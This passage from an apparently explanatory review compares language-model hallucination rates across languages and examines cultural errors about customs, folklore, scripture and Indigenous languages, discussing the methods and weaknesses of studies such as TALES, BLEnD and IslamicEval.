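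The last column shows the effect of steering, which means changing a model's hidden states while it answers. Veselovsky and colleagues took the average hidden state for name questions that mentioned a country, subtracted the average for those that did not, and added the difference to the hidden states during other questions. This improved the answers about cities by 24 points, although the difference was computed only from questions about names. The model had evidently learned which cities belong to which country and needed only to be steered towards the right country. Since one option was always American, steering might simply have moved the model away from American answers, but a similar method also helped when the options came from several cultures.

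Steering can also produce answers about a different culture from the intended one. When the researchers asked Gemma in English for a traditional dance and steered it towards Turkey, it described the dabke, a dance from Lebanon, Syria and neighbouring countries. When they steered it towards Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, which is from southern India.

Naming the country worked better than steering on all four sets of questions, but it had drawbacks in longer texts. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for stories, recipes and other short pieces, those written with the country named were more alike. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, also rated them as more stereotypical.

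Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use what they can infer about a user. They wrote conversations in English for users from ten countries, with clues such as a French shop or a Korean phone number. Each conversation ended with a question about an image whose answer needed a unit, such as the temperature on a thermometer or the price of a chair. A reply counted as correct if it used the units of the user's country, regardless of whether the number was right.

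When asked to identify the country, the models were right about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always right with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly with more clues, even though they were instructed to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models closed most or all of the gap, but the smaller ones still fell short.

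Writing in the local language did not completely solve the problem. Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to Qwen3-VL-32B. The model almost always identified the intended country, but it gave 29% of its prices in US dollars with no clue other than the language, and 5% with two clues. The trial was small and tested only one model.

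Most of these errors are not hallucinations, because a temperature in Fahrenheit may be true even if it is inconvenient for a French reader. These errors matter here because the same failure can lead to false statements about customs. A model may know how Algerian weddings differ from French ones and still describe a French custom when an Algerian user asks what happens at a wedding. *TALES*, a study of stories by language models, similarly found that models made cultural errors in stories even when they could correctly answer questions about the same details.

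### When to ask in English

English is usually the better choice for widely documented subjects, since all the models in Zhang and colleagues' main results did better in English on general questions. For local subjects, English has a smaller advantage, mainly with ordinary models and languages such as Telugu, Nepali, Bengali and Greek. The question should name the country or community, because an English question about "weddings" does not indicate that the user means weddings in Algeria, for example. Zhang and colleagues named the country or community in both languages, so their results do not show how models perform when the user leaves it out.

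Asking in English is more likely to produce worse answers when the local language has plenty of text, as Chinese and French do, or when the model is a leading commercial one or comes from the region. It may also do so when the answer depends on particular words. To explain an Arabic proverb from an English translation, a model first has to recognise which proverb it is. The word "halkhata" could cause similar problems, because people also write it "hal khata" and "haal khata" in Latin letters. Including the original wording in an English question may avoid these problems, though none of these studies tested this.

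Changing the language of the question will not help if the model has not learned the fact. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o in English about the third tier, 44% of the answers it attempted were wrong.

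## Hallucination rates compared across languages

Studies conflict on whether models hallucinate more in languages with less training text, although having less text to learn from should make hallucination more common. The study with the most languages found no link between a language's resources and how often models hallucinate in it, while others found rates several times higher in languages with less text. Differences in the questions and automatic detectors the studies used probably explain most of the conflict.

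### No correlation across 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested 11 openly available models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights, in 30 languages ranging from German and Chinese to Basque and Sindhi, but not English. They picked random articles from each language's edition of Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write two questions about nearly every article, producing 51,133 questions in total. The models answered at length without seeing the articles. A detector then compared each answer with the article and flagged the tokens it classed as hallucinated.

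The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected its count with the formula given earlier: precision times flagged tokens, divided by recall times all tokens. For example, 800 flagged tokens out of 10,000, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5, give an estimated rate of 9.6%.

Each model's average hallucination rate across the languages was between 7% and 12% of tokens. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. Across all 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. However, a sample of 30 languages could easily miss a modest correlation, since the true correlation could be as strong as about 0.36 in either direction even if the measured one were zero.

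Much of the difference between the Sindhi and Hebrew hallucination rates comes from the correction for detector errors. In tests, the detector caught 69% of hallucinated tokens in Sindhi but only 33% in Hebrew, so the formula multiplied the detector's count by about 1.2 in Sindhi and 2.5 in Hebrew. The published rates imply that the detector flagged about 4.9% of tokens in Sindhi and 6.7% in Hebrew. If it had caught the same share of hallucinated tokens in Hebrew as in Sindhi, the corrected Hebrew rate would have been about 8%. The larger correction may be right, since a detector that misses two-thirds of the errors undercounts them. But the detection percentages depend on test labels from GPT-4, which no human annotators checked in either language.

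The study also found that models supporting more languages hallucinate more. The correlation between a model's average rate and its developer's official count of supported languages was 0.88, with a p-value of 0.049. If there were no link, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty. A correlation of 0.88 gives that p-value only with five data points, although the models came from six families. With so few points, a single family can create the trend. Google's Gemma officially supported only English and had the lowest rates, but it may have done well for other reasons, such as better training data.

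Official counts are also a doubtful measure of how many languages a model can handle. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) asked newer models which languages they support, and the lists changed with the wording of the question. The combined lists contained 18 languages for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 187 for GPT-5.4. The models also listed languages that they could not reliably identify in a text.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that the gap in hallucination rates between small and large models was wider among models that support more languages. This may be because small models have too little capacity to learn many languages well, but the result depends on a few model families.

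### Studies that found a gap

Thoresen and Smart tested five models on questions about Wikipedia passages, with 1,000 questions in each of four languages. Every correct answer appeared word for word in the passage. The table gives the full results by token and by answer.

| Language | Qwen3-0.6B, share of tokens | Qwen3-0.6B, share of answers | Four larger models, share of tokens | Four larger models, share of answers |
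|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 7% | 1–2% | 1–3% |
| German | 9% | 17% | 3–5% | 4–6% |
| Danish | 17% | 52% | 7–8% | 8–13% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 60% | 15–20% | 18–27% |

Even the larger models, with 12 to 70 billion parameters, had hallucination rates about ten times higher in Icelandic than in English. The models did not need to recall any facts, so if the detector is right, these errors come from a weak command of Icelandic.

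Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, tested recall instead. They asked six models for biographies of 485 people in 19 languages and scored the answers with a method called FActScore.

1. A language model, in this case Mistral 7B, splits the biography into short statements that each contain one fact.
2. A program finds the relevant passage in Wikipedia for each statement, and Mistral judges whether the passage supports it.
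3. The score is the share of supported statements, with a penalty if the biography contains fewer than ten.

For the results in the table, the researchers wrote the request in the target language, translated the answer into English and checked it against the English Wikipedia. The last column is an estimate based on the averages and does not include the penalty for short biographies.

| Languages | Score | Facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography |
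|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 82 | 23 |
| Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Polish | 69.3% | 73 | 22 |
| Vietnamese, Turkish, Persian, Korean, Arabic, Hungarian, Thai, Hindi | 61.3% | 59 | 23 |
| Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili, Javanese | 47.6% | 34 | 18 |

Biographies in Tamil and Swahili contained slightly fewer false claims on average than those in English, but only because they were so short. More than half of the content in the Tamil and Swahili biographies was unsupported.

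Everyone on the list was famous enough to have a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages, and a large share were American, so the gap has little to do with rare facts. Part of the gap came from the language of the request. When the researchers wrote the request in English and asked for an answer in the target language, the score in the lowest group rose from 47.6% to 56.9%.

In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) asked models 99 questions in Burmese about the disease mpox and 50 general questions in Armenian. Software compared each answer with a reference answer and classified it as agreeing, contradictory or neutral. The hallucination rate is the share of all answers classified as contradictory.

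In Burmese, the hallucination rate ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on the model and the prompt. One false answer was that children cannot catch mpox. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 19.2% to 6.2%. SeaLLM, a small model built for Southeast Asian languages, had a rate of 5% with a plain prompt, but 40–50% of its answers were very generic. A vague answer usually counts as neutral, so a model can lower its rate by giving less information.

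In Armenian, the hallucination rate was 24–30% when the prompt included a paragraph of background and 32–56% when it did not. These figures are unreliable because human checkers often disagreed with the software that graded the answers. Without the paragraph, the software classed 16 of the 50 answers from a large Llama model as contradictory, but the checkers judged 11 of those to be true. The software rejected a correct answer that gave "thermionic emission" as another name for the Richardson–Dushman effect. It also accepted false answers, such as one that said trials ended in March 1945 when they ended in March 1947.

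Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. For Gemini 2.5 with the paragraph, the checkers' table lists 17 true answers that the software classed as contradictory, but the published rate of 30% implies only 15 contradictory answers in total. Trivedi and colleagues did not test a high-resource language, so their results show that models hallucinate in Burmese and Armenian, but not that they do so more than in English.

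Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, report many more hallucinations in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin. This evidence is weak because they translated everyday conversations and counted off-topic replies as hallucinations. When the other speaker asked "how old are your kids?" in Hindi, GPT-3.5 replied that it would be happy to help answer the question, which is unhelpful but not false. Their measures also disagree. On one set of conversations, GPT-4o's Hindi replies scored 99.9 out of 100 on one test of consistency and 8.1 on another.

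### Tokens, answers and length

Published hallucination rates for Arabic alone range from about 4% to over 80%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated that three models hallucinated 4–10% of their tokens in Arabic. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman found that three other models, including OpenAI's o3, gave factual hallucinations in more than 80% of their responses. Alansari and Luqman counted whole responses rather than tokens and chose questions likely to provoke errors, so the two results don't contradict each other.

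The main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Task | Unit | What checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Answer at length from memory | Tokens | Trained detector, with a correction for its mistakes |
| Thoresen and Smart | Find the answer in a passage | Tokens and answers | Trained detector, without a correction |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Write a biography from memory | Facts | Mistral 7B |
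| Trivedi and colleagues | Answer with or without a paragraph | Answers | Software that compares two texts |

Answer length has a large effect on rates by token. In slides about her benchmark, Thoresen (2026) gives the example of a question about which award a screenwriter was nominated for. The correct answer is "Saturn Award". In the false answer, "Golden Globe Award in 1984", four of the five words count as hallucinated, a rate of 80%. The same four words in an otherwise correct answer of 100 words would give a rate of 4%. This may be why Thoresen and Smart's token rates in Icelandic are so much higher than those of Obaid ul Islam and colleagues in any language.

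For every model that Thoresen and Smart tested, the hallucination rate rose from English to German to Danish to Icelandic, whether they counted tokens or answers. So the choice of unit doesn't explain why one study found a trend and the other did not.

Shorter answers in lower-resource languages do not fully explain the differences in hallucination rates. In the study of 30 languages, answer length had almost no correlation with the hallucination rate (−0.05). In the biographies that Chataigner and colleagues collected, the error rate rose as language resources declined, even though the biographies became shorter.

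Length could still matter if a model gives only safe generalities in a language it handles badly, as SeaLLM did in Burmese. Such a model would have a low hallucination rate even though its answers were of little use. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues read 60 answers from one model in German and Arabic and found that most were fluent and relevant, but 10% repeated words or sentences, and in 5% the model declined to answer. They did not do the same for Sindhi, where such problems seem more likely.

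### Easy questions for small languages

The choice of questions is a better explanation. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles that were at least 2,000 characters long, had a good record of collaborative editing, and had not been marked by editors as unfinished or lacking references. The detector needs a reliable text to compare answers with, but these rules remove many of the short, neglected articles where a small Wikipedia would cover a local shrine or a minor poet. Only 519 Sindhi articles and 186 Hindi ones remained, compared with 999 in Hebrew.

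The rules may also have made the questions easier in small languages than in large ones. A random German article that meets them could be about a village of 300 people, because the German edition covers such places in detail. A long and much-edited article in Sindhi is more likely to cover a country, a famous person or a major event, which a model can also learn about from English text. Easier questions would hide the effect of a model's weaker skills in small languages. This is an inference, since the researchers did not compare how famous the subjects were across languages.

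*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that wrong hints misled several models more easily in Indian languages than in English. But the models also did worse in Indian languages without hints, answering 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% in English. Because the two sets of questions differed in subject and difficulty, the researchers declined to conclude that language was the cause. The same caution applies to the rates for Sindhi and Hebrew.

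Chataigner and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the same people in every language, so their study is the best evidence of the four that the language itself affects the rate. But their study covers only famous people, and Thoresen and Smart supplied the answer in the passage, so neither measured what happens when a question is both in a low-resource language and about something obscure. In the FactNet test, GPT-4o's error rate roughly doubled on facts from the least-resourced tier, even in English. Someone who asks in Sindhi about a local shrine probably faces both problems, so their risk could be higher than any of these comparisons suggests.

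The choice of languages also biases the comparison towards a small gap. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues considered languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil but dropped them because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data. One would expect the most hallucinations in these languages.

Discarding unusable answers can have a similar effect. Chataigner and colleagues did not score answers in the wrong language, and the models rarely answered in Malay or Javanese. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a later study of step-by-step reasoning, found that 97% of outputs were valid in English but only 35% in Yoruba. If the valid Yoruba outputs come mostly from easier questions or better models, comparing them with the English outputs will make the models look better in Yoruba than they are.

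### Detectors that few people have checked

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had human annotators check the detector's test data in only five languages, all high-resource: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25, they relied on errors that GPT-4 had inserted into its own answers. To justify this, they calculated hallucination rates for the five languages with both the human and the GPT-4 labels and found a correlation of 0.83.

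That correlation offers limited reassurance, because both calculations start from the same number of flagged tokens and differ only in the correction. The choice of labels matters a good deal for individual languages. With GPT-4's labels, Llama-3-8B had almost the same rate in German (11.5%) and Turkish (11.8%). With human labels, the German rate fell to 8.7% and the Turkish rate rose to 13.2%. If the correction can create a gap this large between two well-resourced languages, it could also create or hide one between Sindhi and Hebrew.

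Another weakness of the formula is that a detector's precision depends on how many errors there are to find. GPT-4 inserted nearly five errors on average into each short test answer, and real answers probably contain fewer. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 30% of the tokens in the test data are hallucinated, its precision is 86%. The table shows what happens when researchers apply that precision to real answers.

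| True rate in real answers | Tokens flagged | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.25% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

The estimates are too high, and a language with twice the true hallucination rate of another appears to have only 1.4 times the rate. These numbers are invented, so the size of the effect in the study is unknown, but it would tend to make hallucination rates look more alike across languages than they are.

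Thoresen and Smart did not correct for false alarms, and they warn that their detector may produce more of them in low-resource languages, which would exaggerate the gap. The comparison between German and Danish is the safest, because the detector labelled about 90% of test tokens correctly in both. The larger models still had higher hallucination rates in Danish (7–8% of tokens) than in German (3–5%). The Icelandic figures could include more false alarms, but these would have to make up most of the flagged tokens for the true rate to be as low as in English.

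The method of Chataigner and colleagues probably exaggerates the gap too. The English Wikipedia usually scored only 90–100% even when checked against itself, and Wikipedia pages in other languages scored much lower against it, although people had written most of them. Some facts counted as hallucinations were therefore probably true but either missing from the English page or mistranslated.

Checking answers against Wikipedia in the same language avoids translation but depends on how well the judge knows that language. With this method, the lowest group scored 44.4%, and the score for Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French and Polish fell to 58.5%. Small models can judge very poorly in languages other than English. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B received the correct evidence for each claim and judged 80% of claims correctly in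 English, but only 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian.

Human checks are still rare. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) used a newer model to judge the facts in biographies and had two people check eight biographies each in English, German and Hindi. The checkers did not speak German or Hindi, so they read machine translations.

The evidence favours a real gap in hallucination rates between languages, at least for the models in these studies. The biographies of the same people and the Danish and German comparison both support this. The study that found no correlation had several features that could have hidden a gap, but its result is still a good reason not to predict a language's hallucination rate from the size of its Wikipedia alone.

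### Models of late 2026

All of these rates come from models that are out of date. Chataigner and colleagues tested Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used models of the same generation, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Thoresen and Smart used Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Cogito models from 2025. Trivedi and colleagues included Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced.

No comparable rates by language seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly on ECLeKTic, a test in 12 languages, the lowest rate among the models compared. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so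 they are closer to local knowledge than questions about a famous American would be. But an average over 12 languages could hide large differences between them.

Newer models do not always hallucinate less. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Some models hardly ever decline to answer in any language. In *HealMed* (2026), which tested models on medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of the open questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu and none in English. Refusals this rare can do little to protect speakers of Zulu or Swahili from false answers, though these figures do not measure how many answers were false.

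Models are not always worse at abstaining in languages with less text. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), two Qwen3 models recognised unsolvable mathematics problems more often in Greek than in English, and rejected solvable ones less often. Mathematics needs no local knowledge, so the result may not hold for questions about customs or places.

Translation tests give some indication of where a gap in hallucination rates is most likely to persist. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages and scored the quality. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 in high-resource languages, 89.9 in medium-resource ones, such as those of South Asia and northern Europe, and 75.4 in low-resource languages of Africa and South America. The next best model scored 43.7 in the low-resource group. If models hallucinate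 less in languages they handle better, the gap has probably narrowed for languages like Danish and Hindi but remains wide for many African ones.

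## What models get wrong about customs, folklore and religion

Most of the studies that compare languages asked about famous people or well-documented subjects. Questions about customs, stories and sacred texts are harder to write and mark, because the right answer is often whatever a community does or believes, and its members may disagree. In studies of these subjects, models' error rates have ranged from below 10% to above 90%, depending largely on whether the models had to choose an answer or produce one.

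### Everyday customs

BLEnD, the 2024 test of everyday knowledge, covers topics such as what people eat, when they have dinner and how they spend holidays. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote and answered the questions without search engines or language models. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 combinations of language and place for a competition. At least five local speakers answered the questions for each new combination.

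In one part of the competition, a system had to write a short answer, and a program checked whether it matched one that local speakers had given. The other part was multiple choice, with all questions in English. The system chose from four answers, each from a different country or region, and the correct one was the answer that had received the most votes locally. GPT-4.1, which the organisers ran for comparison, got an average of 59.5% of the short answers and 92.7% of the multiple-choice questions right. The table shows its scores for some of the places that appeared in both parts.

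| Place and language | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31% | 43% | 85% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41% | 60% | 91% |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46% | 54% | 93% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 65% | 58% | 94% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66% | 54% | 89% |
| France (French) | 79% | 67% | 97% |

Guessing explains little of the difference between the two parts. If GPT-4.1 had known 59.5% of the answers and guessed the rest at random from four options, it would have scored about 70%. Strict marking explains some more. When one team had people mark its system's Persian answers, they scored them 18 percentage points higher than the marking program had. If that gap held everywhere, adding 18 points and guessing the rest would bring GPT-4.1 to about 83%.

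The answer options probably account for much of the rest. Because the wrong answers come from other countries, a model can often rule them out without knowing the local custom. It could identify an Irish breakfast, for example, by recognising that the other three are Korean, Mexican and Ethiopian. People who ask a chatbot about breakfast in Ireland usually don't give it options to choose from.

Some scores on the original questions may also be too high. BLEnD has been public since 2024, and two teams got every short answer right for China. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected that developers had trained models on the data, so they based their main results on the new places. The questions for those places are mostly translations of the old ones, but the answers are new.

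Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to this way of making questions, in which researchers take a question written in one country, such as which indoor sport is most popular in Spain, and substitute the names of other countries. The resulting questions suit no country in particular. Branco and colleagues found one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving, and Uzor and colleagues found the same question about Northern Nigeria. BLEnD's respondents could reply that a question did not apply to their culture. Such a question could therefore usefully test whether a model invents a dish, but only if the scoring rewards a model for rejecting the premise.

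Other questions have no single answer, such as what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. Branco and colleagues argue that such questions invite stereotypes, because people have to generalise about a whole country. They also object to naming the country in the question, since users seldom say where they are from. Their example is an AI assistant that described a nuclear family as two parents and their children in one household, which they take as a sign of poor alignment with Chinese culture. The example is weak, because the term means the same in China, but the general objection is stronger, given how much naming the country improved models' answers in the tests described earlier.

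### Folklore and tradition

The Bengali test by Chowdhury and colleagues covers food, religion, history, entertainment, events and people. They collected its terms by following links from the Bengali Wikipedia page on Bangladesh, so it tests culture that is already documented. Even so, GPT-4o found the right term for only 42% of the questions on religion, 29% on people and 27% on history.

When the researchers supplied the Wikipedia text with each question, the six models' accuracy rose from 27–38% to 66–86%. Some improvement was likely because the text contained the answer, but the size of the increase suggests that the models could read Bengali fairly well and mainly lacked the facts. Poor reading, unclear questions or the exact-match requirement must explain the 14–34% of questions they still missed, and probably some of their errors without the text.

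Training for the region made little difference. Mistral Saba, a model built for the Middle East and South Asia, scored 29.6% without the text, compared with 27.0% for Mistral Small, a general model of the same size.

Uzor and colleagues drew their Igbo questions from the community instead of the web. The questions cover food, festivals, kinship, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One asks why a family may bury a child without mourning rites. Answering it requires knowledge of the *ogbanje*, a spirit child who repeatedly dies and returns to the same mother.

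In the multiple-choice version, each wrong option represents a particular misunderstanding. The proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke" means that people share resources among the extended family first and the nuclear family second. One wrong option gives the Western idea that each individual receives an equal portion, regardless of family hierarchy. Other questions have wrong options taken from the neighbouring Yoruba or Hausa, or from general ideas about Africa.

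The two versions of the test gave very different results on the same 59 questions. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. None of the other six models gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. Partial credit would not have raised GPT-4o mini's score much, since the published averages imply that only about 3 of its 177 explanations received the middle mark.

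A native-speaking linguist judged 93% of the answers to English prompts to be mainly hallucination and 4% to be correct. When the questions were in Igbo, roughly 30% of answers broke down altogether. One 167-word answer repeated the same word over and over. A reader would recognise that as a failure, but would not notice that a ritual's meaning was invented if the answer was in good English.

For six of the eight models, factual accuracy did not change significantly when the question was in Igbo instead of English. Uzor and colleagues conclude that these models have not learned the culture in either language. That is probably right, although the English scores were so close to zero that they could hardly have fallen further in Igbo. But Gemini's average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when the instructions and question were both in Igbo, so it may have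 learned things from Igbo text that it could not use in English.

The 93% figure depends on the judgement of one linguist, who gave every answer the same mark for accuracy as for richness of detail. Uzor and colleagues argue that an answer cannot be culturally rich if it is wrong, but that would not explain why no accurate answer lacked detail. The linguist may have formed one overall opinion of each answer. A second judge might have given higher marks, though perhaps not high enough to bring the explanations close to the multiple-choice scores.

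### Stories

A story with invented characters can still misrepresent a culture. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people in India to comment on stories that GPT-4 had set in their home regions. One story described stalls selling chicken tikka near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh site, although selling meat there would violate religious custom. Another called a *phuphaji* an aunt, but the word means the husband of one's father's sister. The researchers used the comments to define seven kinds of misrepresentation: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, language errors and logical errors.

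They then recruited 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each person read five stories set in a place they knew well. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the 540 stories. The readers marked 2,925 misrepresentations, or 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories. A spelling mistake or a cliché counts as much as a false statement about a ritual, so these figures are not hallucination rates.

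Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more misrepresentations than those in English, and stories in nine languages with less text had about four times as many. Most of the increase came from language errors, while cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the nine languages.

Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to those stories having fewer foods, rituals and other cultural items. That can only be part of the reason. The average story contained about 69 such items, and the median was only 11 lower in the nine languages than in English, yet the inaccuracies halved. Some readers may also have marked a badly written sentence as a language error and overlooked a cultural mistake in it.

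The setting had a clearer effect on cultural errors. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation each than those set in cities of a million or more, and cultural and factual errors increased the most. One would expect this if the models had seen less text about small towns.

Counting errors per story also favours models that include less cultural detail. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest misrepresentations, at 3.5 per story, but it used only 46 cultural items per story and got 8.6% of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 per story but used 87 items and got 4.5% wrong.

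To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into 1,683 direct questions. One story had placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a Manipuri war hero, at the Polo Ground instead of the Khongjom War Memorial, so the researchers asked where in Manipur the statue stands. The models answered 76.9% of the English questions correctly and 59.8% of those in Indian languages. They did about as well on the questions drawn from their own mistakes, averaging 76% and 60%. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge to avoid most of the errors but failed to apply it.

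The direct questions were easier in some ways. About 43% of the English ones were multiple-choice or true/false, and a question about a statue draws attention to a detail that was one of dozens in the story. But a model that guessed half of the multiple-choice and true/false questions correctly and missed everything else would have scored only about 21% in English, so the models must have learned many of the facts they got wrong in stories.

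That seems to conflict with the Igbo results, where the models could explain almost nothing. The models in *TALES* were mostly newer, though, and its questions usually had one-word answers. A model may well have learned where a statue stands but not what a broken kola nut means to a family.

### Scripture and religious law

Quotations from scripture are easier to check because an authoritative text exists. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) asked models 251 questions in Arabic and told them to support their answers with Qur'anic verses and Hadiths (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did). Experts compared each quotation with the Qur'an or six major Hadith collections. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

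| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct | False quotations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam 7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, with extra Arabic training | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% | 1.7 |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% | 5.3 |

The models built or further trained for Arabic quoted far more accurately than the two general models. But Allam quoted so often that its average answer contained slightly more false quotations than Qwen's. Jais had the fewest false quotations per answer because its answers averaged only 46 words. All the models did worse on Hadiths than on Qur'anic verses. Mubarak and colleagues suggest this is because the Hadith collections are much larger and less uniform than the Qur'an.

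These figures do not separate small errors from invented text. The competition's rules count a wrong vowel mark as a mistake, and one vowel can change a verse's meaning. A verse in the ninth chapter says that God and His Messenger disown the idolaters. Changing one short vowel makes it say that God disowns both the idolaters and His Messenger.

In the part of the competition that asked for corrections, a program that labelled every false quotation as impossible to correct would have scored 67.5%, and the best team scored only 68.2%. The first score means that the experts had found no genuine text to replace about two-thirds of the false quotations in the test set, which gives some idea of how often models invented a quotation.

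The prompt may have encouraged inventions by demanding evidence, and the models were small. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) describes a milder pattern in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot, in which missing references and overconfident treatment of disputed rulings were much more common than fabrication. For example, a chatbot might write "The Prophet said" without naming a collection, so the user cannot check the saying.

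Models also fabricate details of religious law. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), they fabricated 50–70% of their answers on average when they had to list the conditions of a ruling or compare rules. Fabrication rates ranged from 24% to 64% when they had to attribute an opinion to its source. They were more reliable on general legal principles, which fits the earlier distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts.

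### Indigenous languages

Most of the evidence on Indigenous languages comes from individual cases, which show what can go wrong but not how often. *AI* (2024), a post from ALTLab, a language laboratory at the University of Alberta, describes a researcher asking ChatGPT for the ten most common Cree verbs, with definitions and example sentences. The researcher called the result gibberish and feared that someone could just as easily generate a thousand such entries for any language.

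Books that look like the product of such requests were already on sale. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* describes *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, credited to Thomas Bear, a supposed expert of whom the reporters could find no trace. They showed a sample to Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor, who said most of the words were mistranslated or made up. The book translated "nikan", which means "in the front", as "all", and Lewis did not recognise "âkayâs" or "kostaw".

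Even the book's subject was doubtful, because Lewis explained that Cree is based on verbs and doesn't fully have adjectives. A request for the most common Cree adjectives therefore contains a false assumption, like the questions about invented concepts described earlier.

Nobody has proved that a language model wrote the book. Three AI detectors classified its introduction as entirely AI-generated, but such programs make mistakes. Amazon removed the book after APTN News contacted it, but similar books stayed on sale.

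Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought a similar book of Ojibwe verbs. In Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she said that the author's name and community change to suit each language. Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* mentions Inuktitut and Yurok among the other languages affected. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can AI Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* cites a 2024 newspaper report that books for learning Abenaki included non-Abenaki words.

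The problem extends beyond books to AI-generated dictionaries and teachings attributed to elders, according to CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026). The Cascade's *AI generating fake Indigenous content*, a summary of CBC's reporting, adds that AI can invent words in Halq'eméylem, a language of British Columbia. To estimate how often this happens, speakers would have to check a random sample of what current models write in their languages.

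### Four kinds of cultural error

The wrong answers in these studies and reports fall into four overlapping kinds. The examples in the table come from the GPT-4 stories in *TALES*, except for the Cree word.

| Kind of error | Example | What a web search might find |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Kostaw" as a Plains Cree word, or a market in Guntur called Guntur Uppala Kambam | Nothing |
| Borrowing from a dominant culture | Carnatic music, the main classical tradition of southern India, at a Kerala temple whose own style is *sopanam* | Many pages about Carnatic music in temples |
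| Stereotype | Pupils in Rajasthan who wear festival clothes to school | Tourist photographs of people in those clothes |
| Merging of neighbouring groups | A wedding with a *kashi yatra*, in which the groom pretends to renounce the world, in a community without that ritual | Descriptions of the ritual in other Indian communities |

Inventions, such as the Persian idioms that models made up, are usually the easiest errors to disprove. The other three kinds of error involve things that exist, so a quick search may seem to confirm them. If the earlier results on detectors apply to customs, software should also flag inventions more easily than borrowed customs.

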